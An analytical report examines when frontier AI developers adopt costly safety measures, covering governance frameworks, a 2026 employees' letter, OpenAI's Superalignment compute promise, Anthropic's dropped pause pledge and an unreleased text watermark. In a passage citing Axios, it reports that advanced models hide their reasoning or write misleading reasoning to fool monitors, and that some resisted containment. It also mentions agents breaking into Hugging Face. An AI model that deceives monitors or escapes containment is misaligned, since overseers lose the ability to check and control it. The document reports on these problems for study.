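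OpenAI's safety leaders advise its executives, who make the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. An executive who rejects the group's advice may have to explain why to the board's committee, which gives the group some power even without a veto. The group's 2025 review of gpt-oss doesn't show what happens when it and the executives disagree, because the group agreed that the model was below the High level.

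Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, senior governance councils review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches an early-warning threshold. One is the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. This fits Nanda's description of how large organisations settle disputed decisions.

Anthropic's policy also gives ordinary employees some means of objecting. At least 200 of them receive the company's unredacted risk reports. Any employee who suspects the officer of a breach can report it to a member of the board. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. These measures help employees who think the company is breaking a rule, but they don't help employees who want a safeguard that no rule requires.

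### Test results and written rules

Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in May 2025 is the best-documented case of test results triggering a written rule. In his essay, Karnofsky says he believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, and that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created.

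Karnofsky helped devise these policies, so he has a reason to think they work. But he is "pretty uncertain" whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy drew Anthropic's security staff towards a few prominent measures, such as limits on outgoing data, and away from many small, dull improvements. Someone who only wanted to defend the policy would probably have left these doubts out.

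A rule of this kind helps staff less when the test results are ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, at which a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. A report is far less disruptive than a halt in training. Because the test result was inconclusive, staff who wanted more than a report would have had to persuade somebody.

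Karnofsky also gives a reason for staff to limit what they ask for. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that if a rule seems unreasonable, the people who have to carry it out will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to dislike safety work in general. Shlegeris similarly warns that colleagues will undo safeguards that get in their way, but Karnofsky works at a company whose leaders are sympathetic. Safety staff may never ask executives for some costly safeguards because they decide that asking would do more harm than good.

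### Recruitment and the threat of leaving

In his November essay, Amodei claims that once a few recruits have told the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice that attracted the recruits. He says the effect is strong but easy to underestimate because nobody coordinates it. He doesn't name the practices in that passage, so the claim is hard to check.

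Even if Amodei is right, this route is unlikely to produce counterexamples to the strong claim. When a company copies a rival's safeguard to attract researchers, the benefit of gaining those researchers must be subtracted from the safeguard's gross cost.

Threatening to leave is a less precise way for staff to gain influence. The most successful such threat at a frontier developer was made to bring back a chief executive, not to get a safeguard adopted. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The company couldn't ignore a threat from nearly all its staff, and Altman was back within five days.

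A safety team is a small fraction of a developer's staff, and each member can use resignation as pressure only once. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable models, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. His departure embarrassed OpenAI but also removed someone who would have kept arguing for safety inside the company.

A resignation puts more pressure on a company if the person leaving can explain it publicly. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Anthropic's current policy rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage present or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Such a concession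 requires almost nothing of the company at the time, but it makes refusing safety staff's later requests riskier.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In a copy of that day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 867 signatories are named and 267 are anonymous.

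The signatories wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

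The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
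| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the totals also include people in sales, finance and other departments. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had focused on senior people.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. This was easy for them, because the signatories asked nothing of their employers and both companies had already made similar proposals. Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace at that point. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic.

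Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought it played down the danger. He objected, for instance, that "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of a test or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it should be, because people with different views of the danger could all sign. The organisers gained support by asking for less, much as a safety team does when it limits what its proposals demand of the company.

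Several costly delays followed the letter, including OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November. Other pressures that predated the letter may also explain these delays. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published two days after the letter, Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The government had also intervened. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

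Within weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders used the employees' letter to press their employers. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause AI development. His letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the signatories' warning about losing control and describes them as the top scientists at the three men's companies. It is not known whether his letter influenced any of the three executives.

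### Executives who agree, and staff who doubt them

The signatories included many of the people who run these companies. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. OpenAI's signatories included Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety, who explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

An executive who agrees with the safety staff can give them what they want without a dispute. This is probably the fastest route, but it leaves the least evidence of what staff contributed. If a researcher spent a year convincing Pachocki that training should have limits, and Pachocki then convinced Altman to adopt them at OpenAI, the researcher would have changed the outcome, but outsiders would see only two executives acting on their own convictions.

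Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that staff doubted Anthropic and OpenAI could safely release their strongest models and feared that executives would choose profits over safety. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that some had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

Part of the problem was that an existing safeguard was becoming less effective. Researchers have monitored models by having them write out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another model can check it for signs of rule-breaking. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and that some hide it entirely or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitor. One researcher said that a model smarter than its makers would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing methods would then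 stop working. Some insiders still thought the problem could be fixed.

The article can't show how common these views are. By Trask's figures, the two companies employ about 16,000 people combined, so two dozen people would be about one in 670, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. The July letter makes it plausible that hundreds of colleagues share the concern about control, but its signatories said nothing about distrusting their executives.

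In public, the executives seem to take the risks seriously. Mills notes that Altman called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe" and cited Amodei's essay in support. But an executive can believe this and still release a model when a competitor is about to release its own, which the staff seem to have feared.

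Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. If so, Anthropic had made the decision before the article came out, though the employees' complaints could still have contributed to it.

Politicians reacted quickly. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year. It also reports that in premarket trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time. Nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, and the shares moved a lot that month. But if investors react to worried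 employees, executives have a commercial reason to keep staff satisfied. That would give staff more influence and lower the net cost of whatever they won.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

This report covers cases in which a developer adopted a safeguard, so it can't show how often safety staff succeed. Three other commitments or proposals at the same companies ended differently.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

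How much OpenAI would have given up depends on how fast its computing power grew. If "secured" meant 100 units, and OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that, the promise would come to 20 of the 1,500 units used over four years, or 1.3 per cent. That is less than half of the 3 per cent that Shlegeris imagines for his ten people. But if the team had wanted all 20 units in the first year, it would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's computing power while the company was short of chips and trying to keep up with demand for ChatGPT.

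The team seems to have received far less than that share. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

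OpenAI's leaders made the promise and controlled the chips. Nobody had to announce that the company was breaking the promise, because each refusal was a separate decision about one request for chips in one month. OpenAI had set no public schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell that it was behind until people inside complained.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, contained a potentially far more expensive commitment. According to GovAI, the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

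Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, gives three reasons for it. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. To illustrate this last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

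Karnofsky's essay is more explicit about what Anthropic would have had to give up. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. At the rate of progress Epoch AI measured, a one-year pause would set a developer back about 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, nearly nine times as much as the six-week delay of November 2026.

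Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy, and he says he is excited about it, so this was not simply a case of safety staff losing to commercial staff. He argues that if Anthropic had stopped alone while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, the world would have seen it as raising a false alarm. He also thinks the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, because preparing for the next level had become a choice between desperate long shots and gradual improvement in the hope that the deadline would slip.

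Karnofsky's critics can point to the timing. Anthropic kept the pledge while it required no sacrifice, then dropped it when one seemed likely within two years, as the pessimistic view predicts. Karnofsky replies that the policy was never an unconditional promise, but concedes that it was easy to read it as one and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. When Sanders demanded a pause in August 2026, six months after Anthropic had removed the 2023 pledge, he still quoted it as a standing commitment.

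The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A long pause by one company might have achieved little, as Karnofsky argues, and it might also have been untenable because the company stood to lose too much, as the critics argue.

The new policy contains narrower commitments to delay. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive price, or that had dramatically sped up AI progress:

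- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

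The first of these is Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead, written down as company policy. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. It did so in November, when it voluntarily postponed pretraining. The company has therefore delayed training since it dropped the pledge, but only for weeks and on its own terms.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI never committed to using its text watermark. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI for a time, designed a way to mark a language model's writing so that software could recognise it later. He described it in a lecture in November 2022.

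A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random in proportion. In Aaronson's design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every candidate. The program then picks the token with the highest value of

*r*^(1/*p*),

where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.6. Their scores are about 0.37 and 0.18, so the program writes "cat". Over many sentences, each word still appears as often as the model intended, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*. Anyone with the key can recompute those values, and in a long enough passage the pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance.

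In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a working watermark for about a year but had not released it. The newspaper also reported that, according to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9 per cent accurate when ChatGPT had written enough text. Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had taken part in discussions about it.

Watermarking text takes very little computing, but it was expected to lose OpenAI customers. The *Journal* reported that in an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. People often don't do what they tell surveys they will, but even if only one in ten of that group cancelled, OpenAI would lose about $30 million a year for every $1 billion it earned from subscriptions, for as long as the watermark stayed on.

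OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing the watermark. It said that people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These drawbacks are real, but the technical weaknesses didn't stop every developer. Google DeepMind published a similar method two months later, after trying it on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. The OpenAI staff who favoured release failed to secure it, even though their tool worked fairly well.

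### What separates the adopted safeguards from the others

Several features might explain why developers kept some of these commitments and dropped others.

| Safeguard | Basis | Cost | Public mood | Nearest rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 delay, 2019 | Neither rule nor promise | One-off | Quiet | Able to copy it | Adopted |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Written rule | Continuing | Quiet | Close | Adopted |
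| OpenAI's training halt, September 2026 | Neither | One-off | Alarmed | Close | Adopted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 2026 | Failed tests | One-off | Alarmed | Close | Adopted |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | Neither | One-off | Alarmed | Close | Adopted |
| Superalignment computing power, 2023 | Public promise | Continuing | Alarmed, then quieter | Behind but gaining | Reportedly not delivered |
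| Pledge to pause, 2023 | Written rule | Open-ended | Quiet when removed | Close | Removed |
| Text watermark, 2022 to 2024 | Neither | Continuing | Quiet | Close | Not released |

The two groups differ most clearly in whether the burden on the developer was one-time or continuing. Four of the five adopted safeguards imposed a one-time burden, while all three of the others would have imposed a continuing one. A plausible reason is that a delay is over before anyone can reverse it, whereas a continuing burden can be dropped whenever budgets or executives change. Anthropic's classifiers are the exception, and they lasted partly because engineers made them much cheaper within a year.

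A written rule helped with the classifiers, but it didn't keep the pledge to pause in place. The difference may be that Anthropic could follow the classifier rule and still sell its best models. Competition explains little, because nearly every developer in the table had close rivals. Public alarm looks important, but all three cases from autumn 2026 come from two companies in about ten weeks, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

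Eight cases are too few to establish any of this. If the type of cost had nothing to do with the outcome, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that all four cases with one-off costs were among the five adopted. Adding one more case, OpenAI's continuing monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, raises that to 12 per cent. The judgements in the table are also debatable, particularly those about the public mood.

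The way cases become public further distorts the comparison. Suppose safety staff propose 100 costly safeguards and executives accept five. The company announces all five because they make it look responsible. It has no reason to announce the 95 refusals, and perhaps one in twenty of those leaks. Outsiders would know of about five successes and five failures, and might conclude that staff succeed half the time when the true rate is 5%. The public learned of the unreleased watermark and the missing computing power because people inside OpenAI talked to reporters, but most refusals are probably too small or technical for anyone to leak.
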